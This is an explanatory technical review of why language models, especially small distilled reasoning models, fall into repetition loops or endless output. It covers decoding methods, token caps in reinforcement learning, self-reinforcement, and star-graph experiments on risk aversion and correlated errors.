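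Their experiment also revealed a problem with on-policy distillation. When a student's trace goes badly wrong, the teacher gives worse feedback because it is judging text it would never have written. In Wang and colleagues' alternative, the student writes until the teacher's probabilities indicate an error, and the teacher then continues from the last sound step. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the correction after it, so the student trains on recoveries from its own errors. Average performance on reasoning tasks rose by about 3%.

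Reinforcement learning can also fix a model that doesn't stop. In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained only on examples sometimes kept correcting itself after being prompted for a final answer, until it hit the token limit mid-sentence. During reinforcement learning, it continued to hit the limit for about 2,000 training steps, then its responses shortened to around 350 tokens. The change may come from practice on its own text, or from the reward, since a response that hits the limit before giving an answer is unlikely to be rewarded.

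Some results favor plain copying. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that carefully tuned training on teachers' traces passed on the skills of several specialist models about as well as on-policy distillation. It also cites work in which copying matched an expert trained by reinforcement learning when student and teacher came from the same base model. Foster and Rohatgi's theorems would lead us to expect this, because a student built on the same base model should be able to represent its teacher. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to reduce exposure bias without having the student write anything during training.

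None of these comparisons separates exposure bias from the difficulty of the problems or from the other effects of training. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one student model on the same problems, some on the teacher's traces and some on their own, then insert the same mistakes into their contexts and measure the accuracy of later steps. Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes and found that models which reason before answering were not affected by errors in earlier turns. But those models differed from the others in more than their training, because they could also recalculate before answering.

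### Positions beyond the trained range

Length can cause trouble even in a text without mistakes, because a model needs some way to represent where each token stands. Attention scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one, and many open models build position into these scores with rotary embeddings. The method groups the numbers that represent a token into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares tokens at positions *m* and *n*, pair *i* contributes according to the difference between the two angles,

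(*m* − *n*) × *θ*ᵢ,

where *θ*ᵢ is the rotation speed of that pair. The score therefore reflects how far apart the tokens are, wherever they stand in the text.

Some pairs turn quickly and others very slowly. In a common early design with 64 pairs, the slowest pair turns by about 0.0066 degrees per token. Over a training length of 4,096 tokens, it turns only 27 degrees. At a distance of 16,384 tokens it reaches 108 degrees, an angle that never occurred for that pair in training, and attention scores can be badly wrong. Developers slow the rotations so that longer distances stay within the range of angles used in training, and they train the model further on long texts.

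Because of this extra training, a current model can usually handle the token positions in a 30,000-token trace, but it may not have practised writing one. Reading a long document and sustaining an argument over the same length are different skills, and reinforcement learning usually teaches the second only up to a token cap.

### What a token cap teaches a model

Long traces take a lot of compute to generate, so developers cut them off during reinforcement learning and usually give an unfinished trace a reward of zero. GRPO then penalizes a trace that was one line away from the right answer as much as one in the same group that was nowhere near it.

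In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small reasoning models with caps between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, well below the length the models usually needed for hard mathematics, and then tested them with much higher limits. They measured the effects on a fixed set of problems, so differences in difficulty did not affect the comparison. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on AIME problems in one of these comparisons.

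| Token limit in the test | Before this training | After training with an 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Training greatly improved results when the token limit at test time was close to the training cap. At higher limits, the original model kept improving and overtook the trained one, which stopped improving. This reversal appeared in all 18 main training runs, across three models. The trained models hardly ever wrote very long traces, so they had little chance to lose coherence in them. With 64,000 tokens available, the original Qwen model used about 27,300 on average, while versions trained with an 8,000-token cap used about 6,200. On science and programming questions, which seem to need less extended reasoning, the version trained with the 8,000-token cap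 scored only one or two percentage points below the original at the highest limit and wrote far less.

The pattern depends on the cap used in training rather than the test limit, as *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) also found. Models trained with different caps showed the same pattern whether each was tested at its own training cap or all were tested with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

To find out which part of the training was responsible, Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one element at a time. Leaving unfinished traces out of the calculation hardly helped, because the model still had only short successes to learn from. Forcing an answer from each unfinished trace and scoring that answer removed nearly all of the loss at 64,000 tokens, but also the gain at 8,000. The effect also appeared without reinforcement learning. A model that learned from its own correct traces of under 4,000 tokens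 did slightly better than the original at the highest limit. One that learned from longer traces, cut at about 4,000 tokens and completed with a forced answer, scored 38 points worse. The naturally short traces probably came from easier problems, so this comparison doesn't hold difficulty constant.

Early stopping is only part of the explanation. The researchers took a model trained with a 4,000-token cap, replaced its final answer with the word "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times. Its AIME accuracy at the highest limit did not change. But the model added only about 2,600 tokens, so its output was still far shorter than the lengths at which the original model did best. All the models were small, with four to five billion active parameters, so the size of the effect in a leading model with a much higher cap is unknown.

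There is less evidence about what happens when models write far past their training length. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, special training schedules let models benefit from traces about three to four times as long as the training cap. Beyond that, accuracy stopped rising and the traces became wordy and repetitive. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar contexts, which would make it a form of exposure bias that develops as traces get longer.

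Their own method avoids such contexts by having the model reason for a limited stretch, summarize its work, discard the full text and start again from the summary. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with a budget of 16,000 tokens raised its score on a 2025 mathematics contest from 40% to nearly 70% when it could use 512,000 tokens in total. It could therefore benefit from far more reasoning than it was trained with, as long as no single stretch was too long. However, the gain may not come from the shorter stretches alone, because the summaries also discard failed attempts, and Feng and colleagues found that cutting a failed attempt out of a trace raises accuracy by itself.

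## Early experiments: repetition and endless output in text generators

Language models got stuck in loops years before developers trained them to write reasoning traces. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers studied the problem in models that continued news stories, web pages and encyclopedia articles. They called it text degeneration, meaning that the generated text became bland or repetitive. Most of the texts were only 100 to 200 tokens long, but researchers showed how a loop sustains itself and tested several explanations of how it starts.

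### Probable text and human text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. One method, beam search, keeps several candidate texts at each step and returns the most probable one. Another, top-k sampling, draws each token at random from the *k* most probable.

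| Decoding method | Typical probability of a token | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 67% | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 68% | 28.9% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 29% | 8.9% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 15% | 0.8% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 8% | 0.4% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 4% | 0.2% |
| (Human text) | 8% | 0.3% |

The model assigned its own loops a much higher probability than human writing, so searching more thoroughly for the most probable text would not have helped. Holtzman and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing keeps moving to less predictable words.

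Sampling from all tokens avoids loops but often produces nonsense, because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens are each improbable but together have a significant probability. If that probability is 5% at every step, a 200-token passage avoids all of them only about once in 28,500 attempts.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. At each step, it keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales those probabilities to add up to one, and samples from the set. The set may hold one token where the next word is obvious and hundreds where many words would fit, whereas top-k sampling always keeps the same number. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could occur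 at that point. Neither method changes the model, which still gives loops a high probability.

### How a loop sustains itself

Holtzman and colleagues found that each repeat of a phrase made another repeat more likely. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect, which they call self-reinforcement. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, fed it sentences repeated 100 times each, and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. The test set had 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. In the second copy, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. The model can't have learned this from many direct examples,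 since back-to-back repeats make up only about 0.02% of sentences in those articles.

In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) found that GPT-2 will copy almost any sentence repeated in its prompt. They took the opening of a random article, appended an ordinary sentence one, two or three times, and let the model continue. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the continuation and the sentence was 0.15 after one copy, 0.33 after two and 0.49 after three. For sentences that GPT-2 had already repeated in a loop, the overlap rose from 0.45 after one copy to 0.89 after three.

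Self-reinforcement makes a loop harder to leave the longer it lasts. Suppose the repeated sentence has ten tokens. If the model gives each copied token a probability of 90%, random sampling reproduces the whole sentence about 35% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so 90% of the time. Greedy decoding reproduces it every time in both cases.

This also helps explain why He, Zhang and colleagues saw models recover from bad openings. They sampled at random, and Xu and colleagues point out that a sampled sentence soon departs from the earlier one, which removes the cause of the copying.

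### What starts a loop

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed repetition on the logarithmic loss used in ordinary training and added a penalty to it. At each step their loss is

−log P(correct word) − *α* × Σ log(1 − P(*c*)),

where the sum runs over every word *c* that has already appeared in the text, except the correct one, and *α* sets the weight of the penalty. An earlier word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3. A second stage of training applies a similar penalty to repeated sequences in text the model has written itself.

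In 100-word continuations of Wikipedia articles generated with greedy decoding, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates after ordinary training, 28.3% after training with the word penalty and 5.8% after both stages, compared with 0.6% in human text. The remedy works, but its success doesn't identify the cause of the repetition, because a penalty on repeats would reduce them whatever the cause.

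They also tested the ordinary model on human text. Its best guess for the next word had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the real next word. The model therefore leaned towards repetition even when the context contained none of its own mistakes. Part of this gap may be harmless, because even a perfect model's best guess would favour common words.

Xu and colleagues showed that repetition can change separately from self-reinforcement, the tendency of a model to assign a sentence a higher probability each time it is repeated. They compared two training methods on Wikipedia continuations. ScaleGrad, which favours words that are not yet in the text, cut the share of four-word sequences that were duplicates from 44.2% to 23.0%, but self-reinforcement remained. Their own method, DITTO, uses artificially repeated sentences to train a model to halve each token's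 probability with every copy. It eliminated self-reinforcement, but 22.0% of four-word sequences were still duplicates. DITTO did better on whole sentences, with 2.9% duplicates against 5.2% for ScaleGrad. Self-reinforcement therefore seems to matter more for long loops than for the shorter repeats that can lead into them.

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) traced repetitive output to normal repetition in the training text. An article about lobsters has to keep naming them, so a model learns that copying an earlier word is often right. They divided each of five text collections into six parts, from least to most repetitive, and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, and their output contained more than ten times as much repetition as the training data.

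The six parts may also have differed in subject and style, so the researchers ran a more controlled test on a full collection. During training, they randomly hid repeated word pairs from the model, so it had to predict the next word without them. The table gives the share of duplicate word pairs in the model's output under greedy decoding.

| Training on Wikipedia articles | Duplicate word pairs |
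|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% |
| Same number of random words hidden | 38.3% |
| Repeated word pairs hidden | 9.8% |
| (Human text) | 3.6% |

All three models had the same training objective, so looping comes from that objective combined with text from which the model can learn to copy, rather than the objective alone. When the model could not learn to copy, the typical probability it gave to the correct next word in human text fell from 4.5% to 3.5%.

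Li and colleagues go further and argue that the rival remedies work mainly because they penalize repeated words. Their evidence for this is weaker. Applying ScaleGrad only to repeated words cut duplicate pairs from 47.1% to 17.5%, but applying it to an equal number of earlier words chosen at random still cut them to 23.0%, about four fifths of the same improvement. They also found that DITTO hardly helped, although Xu and colleagues had found that it halved repetition. The two teams used different models and text lengths, which may explain the disagreement.

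Chiang and Chen proposed exposure bias as a partial cause of looping. If they are right, the text should go wrong before the loop begins. They gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of web pages, and about 93% of its greedy continuations ended in loops. They then cut 50 of these continuations off before the loop and compared each with the page's real text. They correctly identified the machine's text in 78% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

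This fits Chiang and Chen's explanation but doesn't establish it, because greedy decoding could produce both the odd text and the loop without one causing the other. With random sampling, the same model looped in fewer than 1% of cases, so exposure bias from its training can't be enough to cause loops by itself. They also did not retrain the model to reduce exposure bias, which would have been the most direct test.

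### Output that never ends

A decoding method can also make output endless even when the model itself is certain to stop. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* for methods that exclude some tokens at every step, including greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling.

Suppose a model has only three tokens, and at every step it gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.35 and the end marker 0.05. If the software samples from all three, the chance that the text is still going after *n* tokens is 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.6% after 100 tokens and shrinks towards zero, so the text ends with probability one. The average length is 20 tokens, counting the end marker.

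Greedy decoding picks A every time. Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 picks only A or B. Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 also picks only A or B, because A alone has a probability of 0.60 and adding B brings the total to 0.95, which passes the threshold without the end marker. The text never ends with any of the three methods, even though the model gives every endless text a probability of zero.

Lowering the temperature without cutting off any tokens has a milder effect. At a temperature of 0.6, the end marker's probability falls from 5% to about 1.1%. The text still ends, but its average length grows from 20 tokens to about 90.

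The proof uses a model built to always rank the end marker last, so it shows only that endless output is possible. To measure how often it happens, Welleck and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, an older type of language model, on Wikipedia sentences. They counted texts that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. With greedy decoding, 12.4% of texts from the simpler network and 1.5% from the more advanced one ran that long. Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.2 produced such texts about once in a thousand attempts, and sampling from all tokens never did. A small GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia, reached a limit of 500 tokens in 37.9% of greedy continuations, though some of these might have ended if generation had continued.

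The simplest remedy is to keep the end marker among the candidates at every step. The text is then certain to end, although it can still loop before it does. Welleck and colleagues also built a model in which the probability of ending rises with every token. After *t* tokens it is at least

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵗ,

where *ε* is a small number that the designer chooses. For GPT-2 they used *ε* = 0.0025, which pushes the end marker above 50% within about 277 tokens, so that even greedy decoding has to pick it. No text reached the limit, but the model became worse at predicting human text. A reasoning model built this way would also have to stop at some fixed length, whether or not it had solved the problem.

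Some endless output comes from a software fault. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka notes that if a program looks for the wrong end marker, a chat model can keep writing both sides of the conversation indefinitely.

### Why loops became rarer, and why they could return

Larger models repeat themselves less, but size did not solve the problem. In tests of the OPT family of open models, Li and colleagues found that repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then only slowly. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

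Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, made a bigger difference. Li and colleagues trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different sets of examples and had each copy continue Wikipedia text with greedy decoding.

| Further training of Llama 2 | Duplicate word pairs in the training text | Duplicate word pairs in the output |
|---|---|---|
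| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca (instructions and responses) | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca mixed with Wikipedia sentences | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia sentences in the same format | 10.3% | 54.1% |

The model trained on Wikipedia sentences in the request-and-response format repeated itself more than before, so the format alone did not help. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the low rate of repetition in the Alpaca examples. But the two datasets differ in other ways, such as subject and style, so this comparison does not isolate repetition as the cause.

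Pipis and colleagues also found little looping in several instruction-tuned models, but severe looping in reasoning models. They suggest that reasoning traces are prone to loops because they are full of backtracking and reflection. In a sound trace for the digit problem, the statement that the other two digits add up to 8 might appear during counting, again during checking, and once more after a different approach is dropped. A model trained on many such traces learns that repeating an earlier line is often the right next step. If the findings of Li and colleagues carry over from encyclopedia articles to reasoning, the model will then repeat earlier lines more often than the traces it was trained on do.

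The older remedies are hard to apply to reasoning models. Developers want small reasoning models to make up for their size by writing longer traces, so switching to a larger model defeats the purpose. Penalizing every repeated word is also risky, because a model has to copy its intermediate results exactly to use them later in the trace.

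## Controlled experiments: why reasoning models loop

Research on older text generators showed how a loop sustains itself, but did not explain why models trained to reason loop so often. To study this, Pipis and colleagues measured loops in nine open reasoning models, then trained small models from scratch on an artificial task in which they could control which steps were hard to learn. They attribute loops to errors in learning, meaning gaps between the probabilities in the training traces and those the model learns.

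### Loops in open models

Each model answered the 60 AIME 2024 and 2025 problems 20 times at each of six temperatures, with each response capped at 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if it contained any 30-token sequence at least 20 times. The table gives the results for greedy decoding.

| Model | Reasoning training | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Traces by DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
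| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Traces by DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Traces by DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Traces by DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | Traces by QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | Traces by QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Traces by OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same, then some reinforcement learning | 45% |

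Within the distilled Qwen and OpenThinker3 families, the smaller models looped more. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. The student is also about a twentieth of its teacher's size, so the gap could come from copying, size, or both. Size alone doesn't explain looping, because the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen is as big as QwQ-32B but looped about nine times as often. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent loops, since a light round of it barely changed how often Phi-4 looped.

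Harder problems caused more loops. For each model, the researchers compared the five problems it found hardest with the five it found easiest. They ranked the problems by accuracy at a temperature of 0.8, so that loops under greedy decoding could not affect the ranking. In one comparison, the looping rate was 51% on the hard problems and 13% on the easy ones.

The two Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often solved the problem, presented the answer and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they hit the cap. They reached that point more often when the problem was easy. Hard reasoning steps don't obviously explain these loops.

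The definition of a loop is strict to avoid false alarms. When the researchers loosened it to 10 tokens repeated 10 times, QwQ-32B's measured loop rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression. Moderate changes to the strict rule, such as using sequences of 20 or 40 tokens, had little effect on the rates and left the models in nearly the same order.

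The rule catches short loops sooner than long ones. If a model repeats a ten-token line, it takes about 220 tokens for some 30-token sequence to appear 20 times. If it repeats a 500-token argument word for word, reaching 20 appearances takes about 9,500 tokens, so a loop that starts in the last third of a 30,000-token trace can escape detection.

In a smaller test on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and students again looped far more than their teachers.

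### Two traces that got stuck

The researchers examined two greedy traces by the smallest OpenThinker3 model. They cut each trace where it went wrong and had both the student and its teacher continue from the same text. If only the teacher could go on, the student had failed to learn something the teacher could do.

One is the trace about two-letter words, in which the student circled before it looped. *Circular Reasoning* reports the same order. The problem pairs the letters A to L at random to form six words, and the student had to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating the rule about alphabetical order. It never worked out the key fact that the last word can contain G only if no two letters from H to L are paired.

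The other is the divisibility trace, about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The student correctly worked out that the four digits in even positions must add up to 18. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. It flagged the contradiction but repeated the mistake about five more times.

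It eventually made a new mistake, which led it out of this cycle and into a search for sets of three digits that add up to 17. It found all three sets but kept checking them in a loop until it reached the cap, instead of counting them and moving on.

The researchers estimated how likely each model was to get unstuck by sampling 50 continuations from each cut and asking GPT-5 to judge whether they made progress.

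| Where the trace was cut | Student, T = 0.7 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 0.7 | Teacher, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: start of the final loop | 1 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Digits: first contradiction | 19 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Digits: final loop | 10 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

The teacher did better at every cut, and the gap was widest in the letters problem, where progress required a new idea. Greedy decoding gave a similar result at the first two cuts. The teacher avoided the loop in all five of its continuations from each cut, while the student either looped immediately or repeated its mistake two or three more times and got stuck later.

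At the last cut, however, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations fell into the student's loop. The teacher might have had the same weakness, or the student's confused text might have caused it to loop. A later experiment in *Mismatch Matters* (2026) supports the second explanation. It cut students' responses 200 tokens after repetition began and had a Qwen3-8B teacher continue them with greedy decoding. The teacher kept repeating the loop in 93% of cases. Once a loop is under way, even a better model tends to continue it, so the cuts made before exact repetition began show more about what the student failed to learn.

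### Risk aversion: when an easy step beats a hard one

Pipis and colleagues call their first mechanism risk aversion, which occurs when a model has to choose between an easy step that leads back to earlier text and a hard step that makes progress. The term does not mean that the model weighs risks.

Suppose there are *n* equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the training traces take the correct step with probability 1 − *p* and an easy step, such as restating the problem, with probability *p*. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Let *q*₀ be the probability it gives to the easy step and *q*ᵢ the probability it gives to hard step *i*. Its average training loss is

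−*p* log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*) / *n*) × Σ log *q*ᵢ.

The probabilities must add up to one. Under that condition, the loss is lowest when each probability equals the share of training examples in which that step occurs, so

*q*₀ = *p* and *q*ᵢ = (1 − *p*) / *n*.

This is Proposition 3.1 of the paper. The easy step keeps its full probability, while the hard steps have to share theirs.

If the easy step has probability *p* = 0.3 and the student can't tell five hard steps apart, each hard step gets 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the easy step, although the training traces made progress 70% of the time. With two hard steps, each gets 0.35 and greedy decoding makes progress, though it may choose the wrong one. Greedy decoding picks the easy step whenever the number of hard steps, *n*, is greater than (1 − *p*) / *p*. Here that is about 2.3, so three hard steps are enough. If the easy step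 brings the model back to the same choice with the same probabilities, it will loop.

The proposition applies to whole steps as well as single tokens, because the logarithmic loss adds up over the tokens of a step.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can use its whole context, so it could in principle detect that it has already returned to the start and do something else. The researchers therefore tested the mechanism on a task called the star graph. A start point leads to a central point, the root, from which several separate branches run outward, and one branch ends at the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, along with the labels of the start and the goal, and must write out a walk from one to the other. A person could trace the route backwards from the goal, but when the branches are long, choosing the right one at the root is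 very hard for a model that learns to predict the next label.

In the training walks, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. A student that learned these probabilities exactly would walk straight to the goal under greedy decoding. The researchers trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on two million such walks. On graphs with five branches of four steps each, the transformer went back and forth between the start and the root, as the proposition predicts. With two-step branches, it could learn which branch to take, and its accuracy was nearly perfect.

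The short branches also let the researchers test the effect of model size. They trained three models on the same task, with the same settings and a larger set of possible labels.

| Model | Returns from root to start per walk (greedy) | Greedy accuracy | Average probability of returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 7.1 million parameters | 53.0 | 5.6% | 0.53 |
| 2 layers, 14.2 million parameters | 10.4 | roughly 30% | 0.36 |
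| 12 layers, 85 million parameters | 0 | nearly 100% | 0.29 |

Only model size differed in this experiment, so it is much better evidence that limited capacity can cause loops than a comparison of commercial model families. The proposition predicts a probability of 0.3 for the return to the start, but the last column shows that the two smaller models assigned it a higher probability. The researchers suggest that networks favour steps that are common and easy to learn, which would make loops worse than the proposition implies.

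### Errors that persist from one visit to the next

Risk aversion explains why a model keeps avoiding a hard step, but it explains less well why a model would repeatedly attempt the step and make the same mistake each time, as in the divisibility problem. To explain these repeated mistakes, Pipis and colleagues propose a second mechanism, in which errors are correlated over time.

The training walks were changed to make the choice at the root easy to learn. Each walk picked one of five branches at random and followed it to the end. If the goal wasn't there, the walk returned to the root and picked at random again. A perfect student would give each branch a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the root.

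The trained model spread its probability almost evenly across the five branches, with about 0.21 on the one it visited most. But the same branch tended to stay slightly ahead from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing it. If the leading branch had changed between visits, greedy decoding would eventually have tried them all. The model's greedy accuracy was close to chance, which is about 20% for a model that picks one of five branches and never changes it.

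The model's second choice also tends to stay the same from one visit to the next, although greedy decoding doesn't select it. The researchers therefore argue that the model isn't simply copying its previous choice from its context. In a related experiment with ten branches, the top choice was the same on 95% of consecutive visits and the second choice on 65%. A plausible reason is that the list of connections doesn't change during a walk, so whatever gave one label a slight advantage is still there at the next visit.

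The training data can counteract this. In another version, the training walks favoured untried branches because each visited branch had a fixed margin subtracted from its probability. With a margin of 0.1, a branch drops from 0.2 to 0.1 after the first visit and the other four rise to 0.225. Training on this small, consistent preference increased greedy accuracy to 100%, and the model no longer returned to branches it had tried.

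The ten-branch experiment combines this mechanism with a hard choice, so it matches the divisibility problem more closely. The training walks took the correct branch with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong branches with probability 0.125. If the student can't tell the branches apart and tries a wrong one, it can then recognize that branch from the history of the walk, and the best estimate of its probability is 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. The failed branch is now the most probable, so greedy decoding picks it again.

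The trained model behaved much like this. Under greedy decoding, it visited its favourite branch about 17 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 15.0% of walks. At a temperature of 1, it reached the goal in 79.8% of walks. A student can therefore repeat a known mistake even if its teacher usually made the right choice.

### How confidence builds up once a loop has begun

In both OpenThinker3 traces, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Xu and colleagues had measured the same self-reinforcement in older models. Pipis and colleagues used the star graph to investigate its cause.

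In the hard version of the task, a model trained only on ordinary walks gave returning to the start a probability that stayed roughly constant or fell as a walk went on. The researchers then replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only goes back and forth between the start and the root. The model trained on this mix gave the return an ordinary probability at first, but that probability climbed towards 1 after several circuits. At a temperature of 0.2, in the version where the training walks never tried a wrong branch, the average number of returns rose from 6.2 to 33.5 with this change, and accuracy fell from 19.8% to 10.0%.

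A short calculation shows why so few examples are enough. A circuit from the start to the root and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary training walk and 1 in a looping walk, so each circuit multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping one by 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. Those odds start at roughly 1 to 1,000, but the probability of a looping walk reaches 71% after five circuits and 92% after six. A model that predicts its training data well should then assign a high probability to the loop continuing. Real training text contains some passages that repeat many times, and a model could learn to continue loops from them too.

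Growing confidence can amplify a loop but cannot start one. When the researchers added looping examples to the task with five equally good branches, the examples had to make up one walk in a hundred to have a clear effect. The average probability of the most visited branch then rose from 0.21 at the first visit to 0.80 at the tenth. But average results at positive temperatures changed only slightly, because random sampling usually broke the repetition before confidence grew. In the version that favoured untried branches, the looping examples had no effect because there were no loops to amplify.

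In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured how repetition makes further repetition more likely in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They repeated sentences up to 200 times and recorded the probability of every token. By the end, the odds that a typical token would continue the loop were at least 400 to 1 in every model.

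Whether a model can still escape a loop depends on the sampling method. Suppose the repeated sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 99.75% (odds of about 400 to 1). If the software samples from all tokens, it completes another copy 95% of the time, so the loop lasts about 19 more copies on average. Under nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9, the looping token exceeds the threshold by itself, so the software excludes every other token and the model cannot escape. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. With this setting, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages were locked by the end of the test, depending on the model, while none were locked without a cut-off.

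Pipis and colleagues kept each model's default cut-offs when they varied the temperature on AIME, so some of the loops they observed at low temperatures may have continued because the cut-offs had removed every alternative.

### Why a higher temperature helps, and what it leaves unchanged

As the temperature rose, the open models looped less and often became more accurate. The risk-aversion example, in which the return to the start has a probability of 0.3 and each of the five branches has 0.14, shows why. The table shows how temperature affects a student that ignores the history of its walk.

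| Temperature | Chance of returning to the start at each visit | Average returns before trying a branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | It never tries one |

The trained transformer averaged 6.2 returns at a temperature of 0.2, which is of the same order as the 9 in the table. Its average was probably lower because, in that version of the task, the transformer became less likely to return as the walk went on.

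Raising the temperature does not help the student recognize the right branch. When the training walks never tried a wrong branch, accuracy stayed near one in five at every temperature, because the student had not learned to try a different branch after going back. A model trained on walks that sometimes explored wrong branches became more accurate as the temperature rose, but at a temperature of 1 its walks were still about 4.4 times as long as those of a perfect learner. A learner that can't tell the branches apart needs many more attempts because it takes the right branch on only 14% of its visits to the root, compared with half for a perfect learner.

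Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap when the errors in learning are large. It works better when they are small, as in the task with five equally good branches, where a little randomness is enough to override a preference of 0.21 over 0.20. A model that escapes its loops by random sampling may still generate thousands of unnecessary tokens before it finds the step that makes progress, and it can reach the cap without repeating itself word for word.

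Chen and Wang's results help to separate the effects of temperature and cut-offs. They had two models write 360 structured texts each, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 with the developers' default cut-offs, 59 texts by Qwen3-4B and 54 by Llama-3.1-8B looped until the limit. Without cut-offs, the numbers were 53 and 40. Raising the temperature to 1, still without cut-offs, reduced them to 24 and 0. In this test, temperature made a bigger difference than the cut-offs, because removing the cut-offs adds only a tiny chance of escaping a loop, which hardly helps when the text has a length limit.

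### From toy graphs to real models

On a star graph, each step is one token, and researchers know exactly which steps go back and which make progress. In a real trace, the same step can be worded in many ways. The student in the letters problem could restate the rule or move on in countless ways, and nobody has a reliable method for calculating the total probability of each. The comparison with the teacher shows that the student gave too little probability to progress. It can't show whether the student divided that probability among options it couldn't tell apart, as the proposition requires, or overestimated the easy step, as the smaller star-graph models did. Both may have happened.

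The details of the toy results also depend on how the models were trained. Pipis and colleagues found that their software had not hidden padding, the meaningless tokens that fill up short training examples, so they retrained the affected models. The correction changed their estimates of how much the models overestimate the return to the start and how strongly looping examples amplify correlated errors. The main findings held, and the error did not affect the experiments on existing language models.

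The evidence from real models is mostly correlational. Looping is more common in small models, in distilled students and on hard problems, as would be expected if errors in learning caused it. But the models compared also differ in their base models and training data, and the Phi-4 loops seem to have another cause. The star-graph experiments show that both mechanisms can produce loops in a transformer, but it is still unknown how much each contributes to looping in any given reasoning model.

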